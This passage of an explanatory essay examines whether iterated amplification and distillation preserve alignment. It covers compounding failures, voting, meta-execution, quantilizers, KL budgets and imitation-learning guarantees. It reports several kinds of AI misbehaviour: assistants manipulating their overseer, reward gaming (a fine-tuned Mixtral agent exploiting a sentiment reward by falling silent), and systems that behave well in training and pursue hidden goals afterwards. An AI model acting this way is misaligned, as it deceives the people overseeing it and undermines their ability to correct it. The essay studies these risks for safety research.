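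Max Harms, who proposed in 2024 that developers should make corrigibility an AI's only goal, defines it more specifically. His corrigible agent "robustly and cautiously reflects on itself as a flawed tool" and focuses on empowering a particular person or group to fix its flaws. He agrees with Christiano that an almost corrigible AI would tend to help people make it more corrigible. But he doesn't expect corrigibility to emerge from training an AI to satisfy people's immediate preferences, and thinks developers have to aim at it directly. His definition still leaves words like "flaw" and "empowering" imprecise. The argument continued into 2026, when follow-ups to *Corrigibility* included posts titled "Against Corrigibility" and "Some subtypes of taskishness / corrigibility".

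Another approach is to describe the failure that everybody wants to avoid. Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), observes that the standard examples of losing control of AI mostly involve violence or coercion against humans, blatant violations of moral and legal norms, or plainly unacceptable manipulation, and that almost any human watching would see that something was going horribly wrong. He treats other cases as less clear, such as a partial loss of control, or a person who deliberately builds an AI to seek power. An AI that threatens people to get its way fails every definition Christiano has used, but the definitions differ on an AI that sincerely persuades its user of something false. Christiano would call this AI benign, and aligned if it was trying to do what the user wanted. To be corrigible, it would also have to be trying to keep the user able to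 discover the mistake and change course.

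## Checking that trustworthy parts make a trustworthy whole

Whichever of these properties developers choose, amplification has to preserve it. They can't assume it will, because a giant organisation of aligned agents can be unaligned, as Christiano himself has remarked. They need an argument that good conduct passes from the members to the group, and then from the group to the next model, in every round.

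### The argument by induction

Christiano gave a clear version in March 2017, when "benign" was still his word for the property. It has two steps, which alternate.

1. If the overseer is benign, and developers know how to learn a reward signal from the overseer and how to stop a trained agent turning malign on unfamiliar inputs, then the agent they train is benign.
2. If the agent is benign, and developers know how to amplify it safely, then H working with many copies of the agent is benign.

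The first overseer is a benign human, so step one produces a benign agent. Step two produces a benign group, which serves as the overseer when developers repeat step one.

Nobody had formalised either step, and Christiano wasn't sure anybody could completely. He still put the chance that the basic strategy would eventually work at "perhaps as high as 50%". By "work" he meant only that it would produce benign agents as good as the best available systems that learn by trial and error without building an explicit model of their surroundings.

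Most of the difficulty is in doing step two "safely", which means making the group more capable without the group acquiring preferences that its members lack. The induction assumes that developers can do this, so an evaluator who accepts the logic still has to ask how.

The induction also relies on separate rounds, in which an agent already known to behave well helps oversee a new one. Christiano expected practical systems to merge the rounds into a single agent, which developers train continuously while H consults it about what rewards to give it. If that agent manipulates H's judgement even once, the manipulated reward may encourage more manipulation, and training can settle into that behaviour. H could guard against this by sometimes judging without help or by consulting an older version of the agent, either of which restores something like the separate rounds.

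### How small failure rates grow

Christiano warned that an agent may be benign only with high probability, and that the probability of error may grow exponentially with the number of rounds. Suppose, for example, that H consults A 1,000 times for each question, and a single bad answer from A spoils H's conclusion. If A fails once in a billion answers, H and A as a group fail on about one question in a million. A perfect distillation gives the next model the same failure rate as the group, so the next group fails about once in a thousand questions. The group after that fails about 63 per cent of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

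The assumption that one bad answer spoils everything is too harsh for obvious errors, but more reasonable for assistants that are trying to mislead H, which worry developers most. In the transit example, H would probably notice if an assistant estimated that a tunnel would cost only as much as a bus shelter, but an assistant trying to mislead H would choose a believable number.

Even if every member of a group is as safe as the overseer, the group as a whole can be less safe. Christiano imagined that one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. Anyone that reliable is about as trustworthy as a person can be. But twenty perfect rounds with two assistants each give a group of just over a million people, and if each of them works for one day, the chance that at least one has the urge is about 65 per cent. Proponents therefore aim to be *safer* than the overseer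 in this part of the scheme, and Christiano's target in the example was a group that goes wrong one day in a billion.

### Voting among copies

Christiano calls this goal reliability amplification, and its simplest form is a majority vote among three systems. If each system fails independently with probability ε, the chance that at least two fail is about 3ε². In the invented example, a vote among three copies of the first group would cut the failure rate from one in a million to three in a trillion.

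Voting offsets the errors added by amplification only if the starting agent is reliable enough. One round of amplification multiplies the failure rate by 1,000, and the vote then roughly squares it and triples the result. Together they change a failure rate of ε to about 3,000,000 × ε², which is an improvement only if ε is below about one in three million. An agent that initially fails on one in a million answers would get worse with every round, even with voting.

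Independence matters even more. The table continues the example with a vote at the end of each round. Its last column assumes that one failure in a hundred affects all three copies at once.

| After round | No voting | Voting, independent failures | Voting, 1% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 | 1 in 1 million | 3 in 1 trillion | 1 in 100 million |
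| 2 | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero | 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 63% | practically zero | 1 in 1 million |

Even with this small overlap, the failure rate rises tenfold per round. Real copies may overlap much more, and one reader of Christiano's proposal objected that nobody can usefully combine three identical agents. Developers could train three systems separately, but systems that learn from the same people by the same method may well pick up the same faults.

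Judgement calls are also harder to vote on than sums, because two good answers may not match. Christiano's procedure has three agents discuss the question, propose one action each, and vote for every proposal they approve of. It then picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. If two of the three agents are adversaries, the vote fails, but that is rare. If only one is an adversary, the other two have to recognise each other, or good proposals, more often than chance. Christiano hoped that even a slight advantage over chance would be enough, because developers could repeat the procedure.

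He listed several ways this can fail. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks one at random. If the honest agents can't tell that the others' answers are good, no vote can bring the failure rate below one per cent. On a long project, three honest agents may each propose the first move of a different plan, and choosing one makes the group depend on the only agent who understands the rest of that plan. To avoid this, they would have to develop a shared plan that the others could continue if one agent failed. The agents also need to be about equally able. The chance that at least one of the three is an adversary is roughly 3ε, and an adversary much cleverer than the others could steer them towards whichever of two honest proposals has a flaw they can't see.

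This discussion leaves each agent less time to think about the question, so reliability amplification reduces ability somewhat. The scheme works only if capability amplification adds more ability than reliability amplification removes. Christiano considered this plausible "but definitely not a sure thing", and thought that cascading failures could be fatal to the approach if reliability amplification didn't work. Training by reward may need less reliability amplification. If the overseer misjudges one answer in a hundred, the average reward shifts by only about 0.01, and a well-trained agent should still avoid very bad actions.

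Another reader asked where these random failures would come from. It seems more natural for particular questions to turn an agent against its overseer than for it to turn with some small probability whatever the question. In that case voting makes things worse, because if an agent fails 90 per cent of the time on some question, a majority vote of three will fail about 97 per cent of the time.

### Making the group harder to attack

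Christiano treats failures that only certain questions trigger as a security problem. He defines an attack as a sequence of messages that causes an agent to stop behaving cooperatively towards the person it is talking to. For example, a clever argument might convince a copy of Christiano to sabotage the project. Security amplification tries to combine many copies into a group that is harder to attack than any single copy.

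His method is to split every question until no copy sees anything complicated enough to contain an attack. To make sense of "complicated", he imagines somebody choosing a question at random, using any strategy a person might use who wasn't actively trying to cause harm. If µ(Q) is the probability that question Q comes up, its complexity is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

A question that comes up once in a thousand draws has a complexity of about 10 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 1,000), and one that comes up once in 10⁸ draws has a complexity of about 27 bits.

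1. Some questions are too simple to split any further. Let k₀ be the highest complexity among them.
2. Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person. The hope is that k_A is greater than k₀, so that the unsplittable questions are all harmless.
3. The group splits any question as complex as k_A, or more so, into pieces simpler than k_A. No member ever sees an attack.
4. The simplest attack on the group must therefore be more complex than k_A. Developers can then build a group out of groups and raise the bar again.

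Step three needs the pieces to be simpler than the whole. Christiano argues that they are, because many different questions lead to the same piece. For example, someone asking whether an event helped cause the Great Depression or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu needs to know when it happened. Christiano's measure treats common questions as simple, so "When did it happen?" is a simple question. If each question splits into 16 pieces, then a piece is simpler than its source as long as nobody could guess the source from the piece with a probability above about 1 in 32. Christiano wrote of this measure that there was "no way that this is the right definition to use".

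He also estimated how much testing step two would take. A person who writes a question every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week produces about 200,000 in a year, and ten people produce two million. He guessed that testers who deliberately looked for trouble would find attacks between ten and a thousand times as often as random questions would. A search equivalent to 100 million random questions therefore seemed easy, and he would have been surprised if it found an attack on a careful, well-briefed overseer. His safe figure of 10⁸ comes from this estimate. He wasn't sure where between 10⁸ and 10³⁰ attacks would begin to appear.

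Christiano proposed doing the splitting with a procedure called meta-execution, in which no copy looks at the whole question. If the agent fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire", one copy can receive a sentence as a list of pointers to words, while other copies each look at a single word and answer questions about it. Together they can work out what the sentence means without any copy reading it. A copy could still come up with the phrase while thinking, so Christiano has the copies vary their wording at random. An attacker would then have to engineer a situation in which they produced the exact phrase anyway.

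Bad arguments are harder to split up than bad phrases. A person can check an argument without rereading its persuasive prose by looking at a list of the steps that led them to accept it. But an attacker might build an argument that still convinces them when they look at the list, again when they review how they judged the list, and so on through any number of rounds. Christiano found it hard to think of a plausible example, and he wasn't sure that an argument able to survive every level of review should count as unreasonable.

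A system with all of these weaknesses could still meet the overseer standard, because the overseer has them too. Security amplification is meant to remove them anyway. Developers start with a person, train a system that inherits the person's vulnerabilities, amplify it into a system with fewer, and train again. The remaining weaknesses should be those of the learning process, which need a separate remedy. But the method limits the overseer so severely that it loses skills such as translation. Christiano later added a note to his proposal saying that he still considered the basic approach plausible, but that it was "now clear that meta-execution on its own can't work."

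### Good members, bad group

Voting and splitting both guard against members who go wrong, but Yudkowsky's objection concerns a group in which nobody does. He asked Christiano what amplification would look like before anyone compressed it into a fast model. Christiano described people who each live for one day and pass messages to one another, with nobody seeing the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy".

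The name refers to philosopher John Searle's thought experiment, in which a person who speaks only English follows written rules for handling Chinese characters so well that the room as a whole appears to understand Chinese. Searle argued that nothing in the room understands the language, since the person doesn't. Yudkowsky thinks the room can understand Chinese even though the person inside can't. But the person couldn't express their own taste in a restaurant order, because they don't know what the characters mean. In the same way, good people who operate the parts of a computer don't pass their goodness on to the program. Yudkowsky thinks this would be true even if they could break the rules whenever their conscience told them to, because they can't tell what the program is doing.

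His test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that he chose because no simple metaphor explains it. Each member of the group starts the day knowing arithmetic and could learn algebra by the evening. He could not see how such people would invent the technique except by blindly running a program that understood it for them, and they would then have no idea whether the program was using it for good or evil.

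Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole, but said his argument had never depended on such a guarantee. In his view, a system becomes unaligned because something inside it is optimising for the wrong thing. He wants to start with weak agents that contain no such optimisation, combine them in ways that make them more capable without introducing it, and repeat. He conceded that aligned members can together carry out unaligned optimisation, and that amplification fails if they do.

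The reply leaves a more specific claim to be proved, that nothing in the process pushes the group towards bad behaviour. One critic thought this was obviously false, because even ordinary people face principal-agent problems, in which somebody hired to act for another person serves their own interests instead. Christiano answered that removing the pressure was his goal, and that he had not claimed to have done it. An evaluator therefore has to look for the pressure in each proposal. Christiano had named two places where it could develop in a group of well-behaved members.

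One problem is the spread of ideas within the group. If some answers make the copies who receive them more likely to repeat them, then over many exchanges the group will fill up with whatever spreads best, whether or not it is true or useful. Christiano feared that such patterns could become powerful agents with aims of their own. An entrant for his prize imagined an attacker who plants the right ideas in people's personal assistants, which start a communist revolution many rounds later. Christiano thought he could probably handle the problem by applying reliability and security amplification to whole groups, but he found it confusing and had no good tools for analysing it.

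Trustworthy parts can also form an untrustworthy whole through search. For example, one member of the group asks, "What does the user want?", and receives a description of the user's values. Another asks which behaviour is best according to that description. Both questions are harmless on their own, but together they make the group optimise for a fixed description, so a user who wants to correct the description becomes an obstacle.

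The search objection for which eric_langlois was among the prize's winners also applies here. Even if all the assistants are honest, some of their ratings will be too high by accident. The top-rated plan is likely to be one of those, and the more plans the group considers, the more that plan can be overrated. A vote wouldn't catch this, because no individual answer has failed.

Christiano accepted that good sense alone won't protect H from this. H would have to know which kinds of optimisation cause trouble and avoid starting them. He could imagine an existing person managing this by being paranoid, but realistically expected success only if researchers understood the theory of the problem better. A well-meaning overseer without that understanding could follow every instruction and still produce an unaligned group.

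Another comment in the prize discussion applied this worry to security amplification. Meta-execution is flexible enough to run any computer program, so an input could contain a hidden one. Each member would handle a harmless fragment while the group as a whole ran the program. Hackers already do something similar when they string together pieces of a program's own code to make it carry out their instructions. William Saunders added that showing each member less information makes it harder for the group to notice such an attack. Splitting questions more finely may therefore make the group easier to attack even as it makes each member safer.

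### Aligned at which tasks, and with how much power

In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that the induction tracks a property, alignment, that doesn't exist by itself, because a system is aligned only for certain tasks and up to a certain level of power. A spam filter is aligned with its users as long as it can't influence which messages people send or receive. If it gains that ability, nobody knows how it will behave.

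He writes T[n] for the tasks the model does in round n, and P[n] for the set of policies it can choose from. Developers can probably guarantee that if one model is aligned on T[n] using P[n], the next model will be too. But they want the next model to do the harder tasks in T[n+1], choosing from the larger set P[n+1], and the guarantee doesn't cover that.

This is worse because the assistants don't know the larger picture. Armstrong's example is an assistant that has to drive a virtuous person to an important meeting and finds a pigeon in the road. Running it over may be acceptable if it is one of a city's thousands of common pigeons, but not if it is the last male passenger pigeon. To decide correctly, the assistant needs either the full context or instructions that cover every such trade-off. Giving every assistant the full context defeats the purpose of dividing the work, and Armstrong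 thinks writing the instructions would be as hard as specifying human values in general.

On any very important question, H, at the top, depends on assistants to summarise the evidence and forecast the results, and they can lead H to almost any decision by choosing which true statements to present. Armstrong notes that the assistants don't need to conspire to do this, since a bias they all share is enough.

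He also describes how such a bias could develop from an innocent habit. H gives the same problem to many copies of the assistant, each with slightly different starting conditions, and stops as soon as one produces a plan H likes. Distillation then favours whatever gets H's approval fastest. After a few rounds the assistants are very good at persuading H, and H has only these same assistants to help notice the persuasion. The human can also be the source of the problem, since an H in an early round who distrusts the people in later rounds might use the assistants to find ways of manipulating them, perhaps for good reasons.

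Armstrong thought developers could easily patch these particular faults. He objected to relying on patches because finding no more faults is weak evidence that none remain, and he wanted a principled reason to expect none. Wei Dai replied that the critique left out corrigibility, which should make a small training error less likely to lead a model to manipulate H, though he said this advantage might be illusory. Someone who worked with Ought, a non-profit studying how to divide up reasoning, hoped developers could inspect the separate tasks and isolate the moral questions for especially thorough testing.

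A different sceptic, in *My confusions with Paul's agenda*, describes the crux as whether corrigibility is a stable equilibrium, like Christiano's ravine, or an unstable one, like his balance beam. The earlier calculation, in which every failure persists into the next round, assumes something like the unstable case. Even if corrigibility is stable, Christiano's argument about small errors doesn't cover a model that has already turned against its overseers.

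Developers can't settle this by testing each model on the questions it already faces. As another prize entrant pointed out, the questions change as the models become more capable, and nobody can sample next year's questions. Christiano agreed that developers need a guarantee about inputs they can't sample. He would tolerate wrong guesses about what the user wants if the system treats them as provisional and does nothing irreversible. He wrote that training a model never to break that rule might be "the diciest part of the scheme."

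### Experiments on splitting up work

The small experiments that Christiano and colleagues ran in 2018 bear on one part of the induction, the risk that A's errors could compound because its only teacher is a group that contains copies of itself. In one of the five puzzles, the team gave A facts describing a way of shuffling 64 items and asked where a given item would be after up to 64 shuffles. In others, A had to follow a chain of 64 assignments to find the value of a variable, add up a function over all inputs that matched a pattern, or trace a point in a tree back to its root.

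The program that stood in for H could split each question into parts. To find an item after 64 shuffles, for example, it could ask where the item is after 32 and then where 32 more would take it. The team trained a second network to imitate how the program split questions, and used that network to generate the training data for A. A was therefore learning from an imperfect imitation of H that consulted an imperfect A. It still learned all five puzzles, using about twice as much computation per question as ordinary training.

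These results are evidence that honest mistakes need not compound when there is no outside measure of success. They are not evidence about sabotage or manipulation, since the stand-in for H always split questions correctly and nothing in the tasks gave A a reason to mislead it. The team also noted that the practice questions have to cover every subquestion H might ask, as well as the questions developers care about. The puzzles came with a suitable set of questions, but the designers of a real project would have to construct one. Where they left a gap, the group would be relying on answers A had never learned to give.

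Another researcher later began adapting the 2018 code to study when amplification and distillation make a flawed overseer's failures more common, and whether developers need reliability amplification. The researcher left AI alignment in 2020 and published the project as it stood.

Developers can test without any AI whether people can work in fragments, by having people play the copies. Christiano suggested asking them to judge arguments in the abstract and checking whether they did at least as well as when they read the arguments directly. He also suggested choosing a simple idea and checking whether a person could make decisions without ever seeing it, even when somebody was trying to show it to them. He spent part of one summer trying meta-execution in a programming project and became more optimistic about it, though he was unsure that it was a practical way to automate programming in the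 short term.

Ought ran more formal tests under the name factored cognition. In one, participants judged short arguments about film reviews, and each person saw a single step without the review or the rest of the argument. They caught some bad arguments by noticing an implausible step. But they disagreed so often about which steps were valid that Ought considered the method brittle, even for arguments only a few steps long. This disagreement matters more in longer arguments, because each extra step is another chance for someone to misjudge.

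Language models have since done much better on work that divides cleanly. *Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks*, a technical note, describes a 2025 system called MAKER, which splits a task into tiny steps and has independent samples from a language model vote on each one. It completed more than a million steps without an error. Without voting, a model that made one mistake per thousand steps would have essentially no chance of doing that.

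MAKER had the great advantage, however, that a program could check each step with certainty. The note argues that the principle extends to unreliable checks, as long as each check approves good answers more often than bad ones and the checks don't all make the same mistakes. According to the note, the second condition is harder to meet when language models do the checking. Another group has proposed a design in which one model writes an answer and several checkers vote on whether it is safe. If too few approve, the model starts again. In principle this can make bad answers as rare as developers like. But the checkers are copies of one model and differ only in the randomness of their output, so if that model can't detect that a plan for the transit system would ruin small shops, adding checkers won't help.

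## Checking that the trained model is no worse than its teacher

Even if an amplified group is as trustworthy as its members, developers can introduce new faults when they distil it into a fast model. The model may copy the group badly, or it may appear to copy it well while doing something the group never would.

### Exact imitation

Distillation would add no failures of its own if the copy were perfect. A model that behaved exactly as a particular person would, in every situation, would be as trustworthy as that person. Yudkowsky granted this in a critique that rejected most of the scheme. He wrote that an exact imitation "possesses exactly the same alignment properties as the human", and that this is not true of a model that learns to maximise a person's approval. He also said he would be more or less happy to give Christiano the keys to the universe and expect to get them back, which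 suggests that he would trust a perfect copy of Christiano too.

He doubted that anybody could make a perfect imitator, because he thought it is usually harder to imitate someone exactly than to outperform them. Building a Go program that beats the nineteenth-century master Shusaku is easier than building one whose play a scholar can't tell from his. A person is much cleverer than a pocket calculator but still needs pencil and paper to imitate one. An AI that could imitate people perfectly would therefore probably be smarter than they are, and developers would have to trust it, or confine it very securely, before the scheme had given them anything trustworthy. In later rounds the model has to imitate whole groups, which is harder still.

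Christiano agreed that perfect imitation wasn't plausible but said his approach didn't depend on it. What an imperfect copy preserves depends on how it differs from the original. Yudkowsky thought developers would have a pretty good guarantee if they knew that a model behaved exactly like Christiano with five fewer IQ points. If they knew only that its outputs were numerically close to Christiano's, he expected the guarantee to disappear quickly, because a clever adversary can do a lot with small changes. If they knew only that a human judge couldn't tell the two apart, they would have no protection from faults that such a judge can't detect.

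Most practical tests can show developers only that no one detected a difference between the model and its teacher. A panel might compare the model's transit reports with reports by real planners and find no difference, even though the model skews its maintenance estimates by an amount too small for the panel to notice.

Christiano hoped to train imitations that could be much less able than the original without being less aligned. He expected them to "mess up all over the place" but not to work towards anything bad. Amplification would then have to make up for the lost ability.

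### X and only X

Yudkowsky calls the main danger in an inexact copy the "X-and-only-X" problem. Developers can often test whether a system does X, but it is much harder to test that it does nothing else.

Yudkowsky's example is an AI that writes a program to solve a Rubik's Cube. Developers can run the program, check that it solves the cube, count the moves and reward the AI accordingly. But the program might also use the computer's memory chips to send out mobile-phone signals, and no test of cube-solving would reveal this. A careless team can train on the test anyway, but a careful team has to solve new basic problems first, and Yudkowsky thought difficulties of this type could plausibly add two years to its work. An exact imitation of a human programmer would avoid the problem, because its programs would contain only what that programmer would put in them.

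Christiano described the cause a little differently. Training that rewards X optimises the model only for X, but it may produce a model that itself pursues Y. His answer has two parts, both of which he considered hard.

The first is informed oversight by a more capable overseer, who would see some of the model's reasoning, for example because the model shares part of its network with a second system that produces explanations. The overseer could then recognise that an action is meant to cause a harmful side effect, but only in the cases it examines. So developers also need to search for the situations in which the model would behave worst, prove that it won't behave badly, or understand its internal workings well enough to see that it won't. In the cube example, the overseer would have to learn from the model's reasoning why the program uses memory so strangely, and the search would have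 to cover the possibility that the program sends its signals only on one particular date.

Christiano said that if someone convinced him that either part was impossible, he would largely accept that his approach was doomed. He had once suggested instead training a huge, varied collection of imitators, assuming that at least one is honest, and consulting a real person whenever they disagree. Yudkowsky estimated that it might take 14 million samples, each of a person thinking for a day, to expose imitators that tampered with only a few messages. Christiano believed a small, fixed number of samples per bad imitator would probably be enough. He had become pessimistic about large collections anyway, and thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom a project.

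### Limiting how much worse the model can be

If developers can't show that a model is as trustworthy as its teacher, they may still be able to limit how much worse it is. Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, designed an agent with such a limit, called a quantilizer, which tries less hard to achieve its goal than an agent that maximizes. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a maximizing AI that tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

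1. Developers choose a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, each with its probability.
2. They rank those actions by a score, such as the expected profit.
3. The quantilizer keeps the best-scoring actions that together make up a fraction q of the base probability.
4. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to the base probabilities.

No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If some actions carry a cost that the score leaves out, and that cost is never negative, it follows that

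expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution.

For the transit system with q = 0.01, a quantilizer would in effect take a thousand proposals that a competent planner might make, keep the ten with the best scores and choose one of them at random. If the planner proposes something disastrous once in a million times, the quantilizer does so at most once in ten thousand times, even if every disastrous proposal gets a very high score. In that case, a system that searched through enough proposals for the highest score would almost certainly choose a disaster.

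The quantilizer fails the strict overseer standard because it may be up to a hundred times as dangerous as the planner. But developers know this limit in advance and can weigh it against the benefit. The limit applies only to costs, and it is useful only if those costs are small under the base distribution. *When to use quantilization* defends a similar assumption by arguing that teachers may forget to penalise some failures, but are unlikely to forget the mistakes they often make themselves. This argument is less convincing for the overlooked shopkeepers, because if planners regularly ignore the effect of roadworks on small shops, the cost is already high in the base distribution and a quantilizer may multiply it.

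*Embedded Agency* (2019), a discussion of problems in the theory of AI agents, adds that nobody has explained where a trusted base distribution comes from or how to choose an acceptable level of risk. Developers who allow more risk will seem to get better performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. A quantilizer also has no particular reason to build successors that are quantilizers. If each new quantilizer used the previous one as its base, every round would multiply the permitted expected harm by another factor of 1/q.

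### Budgets for divergence

Developers of language models usually limit a different quantity, which is how far a model moves from its original version during reinforcement learning. They first train the model to predict human text, then let it try things and reward it, with a penalty for moving too far from the original predictor. Christiano has suggested something similar for distillation by reward, to stop a model from exploiting weaknesses in its overseer. He thought this would be tricky but might help, and he believed developers would need to fix the weaknesses anyway.

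The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over the new model's actions, of the logarithm of how much more likely the new model was than the old one to take them. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If a disaster has probability p₀ under the old model and p under the new one, a budget of b nats requires at least that

p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) ≤ b.

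The table applies this formula and the quantilizer's limit to a disaster with a one-in-a-million probability under the base policy. The figures are illustrative calculations, not experimental results.

| Limit on the new model | Highest possible probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| KL budget of 0.1 nats | about 1.2% |
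| KL budget of 1 nat | about 9.5% |
| KL budget of 10 nats | about 76% |

A quantilizer limits how much more likely each outcome can become, whereas a KL budget limits only an average, so a model can use all of it to make one rare event far more likely. The table shows the worst case, in which the disaster is exactly what raises the reward. Optimizing for reward does not push the new model to use its budget on ordinary mistakes that bring no reward. A KL budget also guarantees that anything impossible under the base policy stays impossible.

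### Optimising on top of an imitation

That property is little help when the base policy is itself an imitation of people. A predictor can rarely be certain that a person would never do something, so it gives almost everything some probability. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes a KL limit unreliable for an advanced agent, even if the people the base policy imitates are entirely trustworthy.

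KL divergence depends on direction, which is part of the trouble. Suppose a person never pulls a certain lever, and an imitator pulls it one time in a thousand. Ordinary imitation training barely penalizes this error, because the divergence from the person to the imitator is only about 0.001 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly also stays within any limit on KL divergence from the imitator, since that divergence is zero. But the divergence from the agent to the person is infinite, because the agent sometimes pulls the lever and the person never does.

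The paper's central theorem concerns situations absent from the imitator's training data. It assumes an ideal imitator that assigns weight to every hypothesis a computer program could express, with more weight on simpler ones. Suppose some event, such as an email to the White House, has never occurred in the training data. The person might go on behaving as usual after it, or might switch to doing whatever maximises the reward. Both hypotheses fit the data equally well, and the second takes only a slightly longer program to describe, so the imitator must give it non-negligible weight. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then start maximising the reward. Switching adds to its KL divergence from the imitator, but only up to a limit set mainly by how simple the reward and the event are to describe.

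The amount of training data doesn't appear in that limit. With more data, the simplest unprecedented events occur and stop being unprecedented, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly, so the safe budget hardly grows. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unfamiliar road conditions after enormous amounts of driving.

To see whether anything similar happens in a real system, the team fine-tuned the language model Mixtral. This agent played a teacher talking to a student, played by an unmodified copy of Mixtral, and received a reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The agent had a KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words). With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too.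 Starting the silence used much of the budget, but continuing it used very little. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more empty replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it did much the same, but less consistently.

Ten nats corresponds roughly to making something 22,000 times as likely. The team doubted that a teacher repeatedly answered remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence in even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations, so the agent had probably moved much further from the human data than from the model of that data. When the team used GPT-3.5 Turbo to compare transcripts, it rated the original model above the 10-nat agent about 85 per cent of the time and above the 20-nat agent about 89 per cent.

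The silent teacher is only a mild failure, and the reward was a poor measure of good teaching. The team also acknowledged that the experiment didn't test the claim that near-optimal strategies tend to be simple. But it showed an agent using a limited budget to move permanently to a simple, non-human pattern, which is the mechanism behind the theorem. The practical lesson for distillation is to measure divergence over a whole task, because a tiny average per word can add up to a total large enough to change the model's behaviour completely.

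### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, taken from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The imitator keeps a set of models of the person that it still considers plausible. It takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to that action. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person what to do.

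If the true model of the person is in the set, the imitator never takes any action on its own with a higher probability than the person would. An agent that stays within a given KL budget of this imitator therefore stays within the same budget of the person, and never does anything that the person would certainly never do. The figures in the table would still apply to disasters that the person might cause one time in a million.

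The 2021 paper also gives a guarantee for the imitator alone. Suppose that some bad event would have probability p if the person acted throughout t steps. Let |A| be the number of available actions, w the weight that the imitator initially gives to the true model, and α a number that controls how many models it takes seriously (a smaller α includes more). Define

S = t² × |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³ and R = S / (27p).

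With a probability of at least 1 − α/w, the true model always stays in the set. The chance that this holds and the bad event happens under the imitator is at most

S / (ln R − 3 ln ln(1 + R^(1/3)))³.

As p approaches zero, so does this limit. It gives some assurance about catastrophes of any size, whereas earlier guarantees assumed a maximum possible loss and a world that could restart after a mistake, as a driving simulation can after a crash. But the limit shrinks very slowly. For extremely rare events, squaring the odds against the event makes the limit only about eight times smaller.

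In a simulation from the same paper, the imitator did well, but the theorem gives no useful assurance that it would. The imitator stands in for an employee at a travel agency who chooses restaurants for three clients, any of whom may leave if the choices don't suit them. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked the employee for help about 487 times per run, and no client left. If we assume that the imitator began by giving each of its half-million models equal weight, the formula gives S ≈ 2 × 10⁵⁹ for this simulation. The limit is then below 100 per cent only for events so rare that writing out the odds against them would take more than twenty quintillion digits.

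The guarantee has other conditions that are hard to meet. The set of models must include an exact model of the person, the developers must choose α well without knowing w, and an action must have the same effects whoever picks it. In amplification, the teacher is a slow group of people and assistants, and the model must be able to consult it whenever it is unsure. These consultations become rarer, but the guarantee doesn't include a time by which they will stop.

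Nobody knows how to build this imitator at a realistic scale either. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a collection of ordinary models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend one where catastrophe is possible. A commenter discussing Christiano's approach outlined a similar idea, in which developers would split the training data into 30 parts, train a model on every combination of ten, and reject any action that at least one model flagged. Even if 20 of the parts contained mistakes, at least one model would have been trained only on good data. But this would require about 30 million models, and the commenter offered the scheme only as an illustration.

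### Whether imitation is safe in itself

These results concern agents that optimise for something beyond imitation. Two of the same researchers, Cohen and Hutter, argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that imitation alone is much less dangerous. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would allow human extinction if they did. An AI that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of a human, so an advanced imitator is unlikely to do it. They also reply to six arguments for the opposite view, most of which describe some part of the imitator taking control for its own ends.

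- Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that good prediction requires decisions about what to think about, and that whatever makes these decisions might seek resources in the outside world. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a component would have seen its choices affect only the computation it belongs to, so the simplest picture of its situation leaves out any effect on the outside world.
- Christiano suggested that a predictor might take seriously the idea that its data come from distant intelligent beings, who could then insert harmful "mistakes". The reply is that it is simpler to suppose that the data come straight from the world those beings would have to copy. Christiano himself claimed only that his argument might be correct.
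- David Krueger proposed that "achieve this goal optimally" may be a simpler description of some human behaviour than "achieve it as a human would". Cohen and Hutter think that an AI clever enough to take over the world could tell human plans from optimal ones.
- In a story by Gwern Branwen, an AI concludes that it is a character in a tale about a superintelligence and acts the part. But a human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so a faithful imitation of the author wouldn't know either.
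- Yudkowsky later pointed out that an AI that can simulate human planning must contain an ability to plan. The answer is that computing a plan is different from carrying it out.
- Hubinger and others described a system that behaves well during training to protect its goals and pursues them afterwards. Cohen and Hutter argue that a component whose only task in training is to approve good imitations is useless, so training should wear it away. They put less confidence in this reply because it depends on the design of the network.

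The two positions on imitation are compatible. An imitator may give a strange, simple behaviour so little probability that it would almost never produce it unprompted, but an optimiser can still seek that behaviour out.

Their opening argument is strongest when the model imitates an ordinary person. In later rounds of amplification, the model imitates a very large group of copies, and nobody has evidence about what such a group would never do. The argument also concerns extinction, and a model could pose no risk of extinction yet still slant its advice about the transit system more than any of the planners who taught it.

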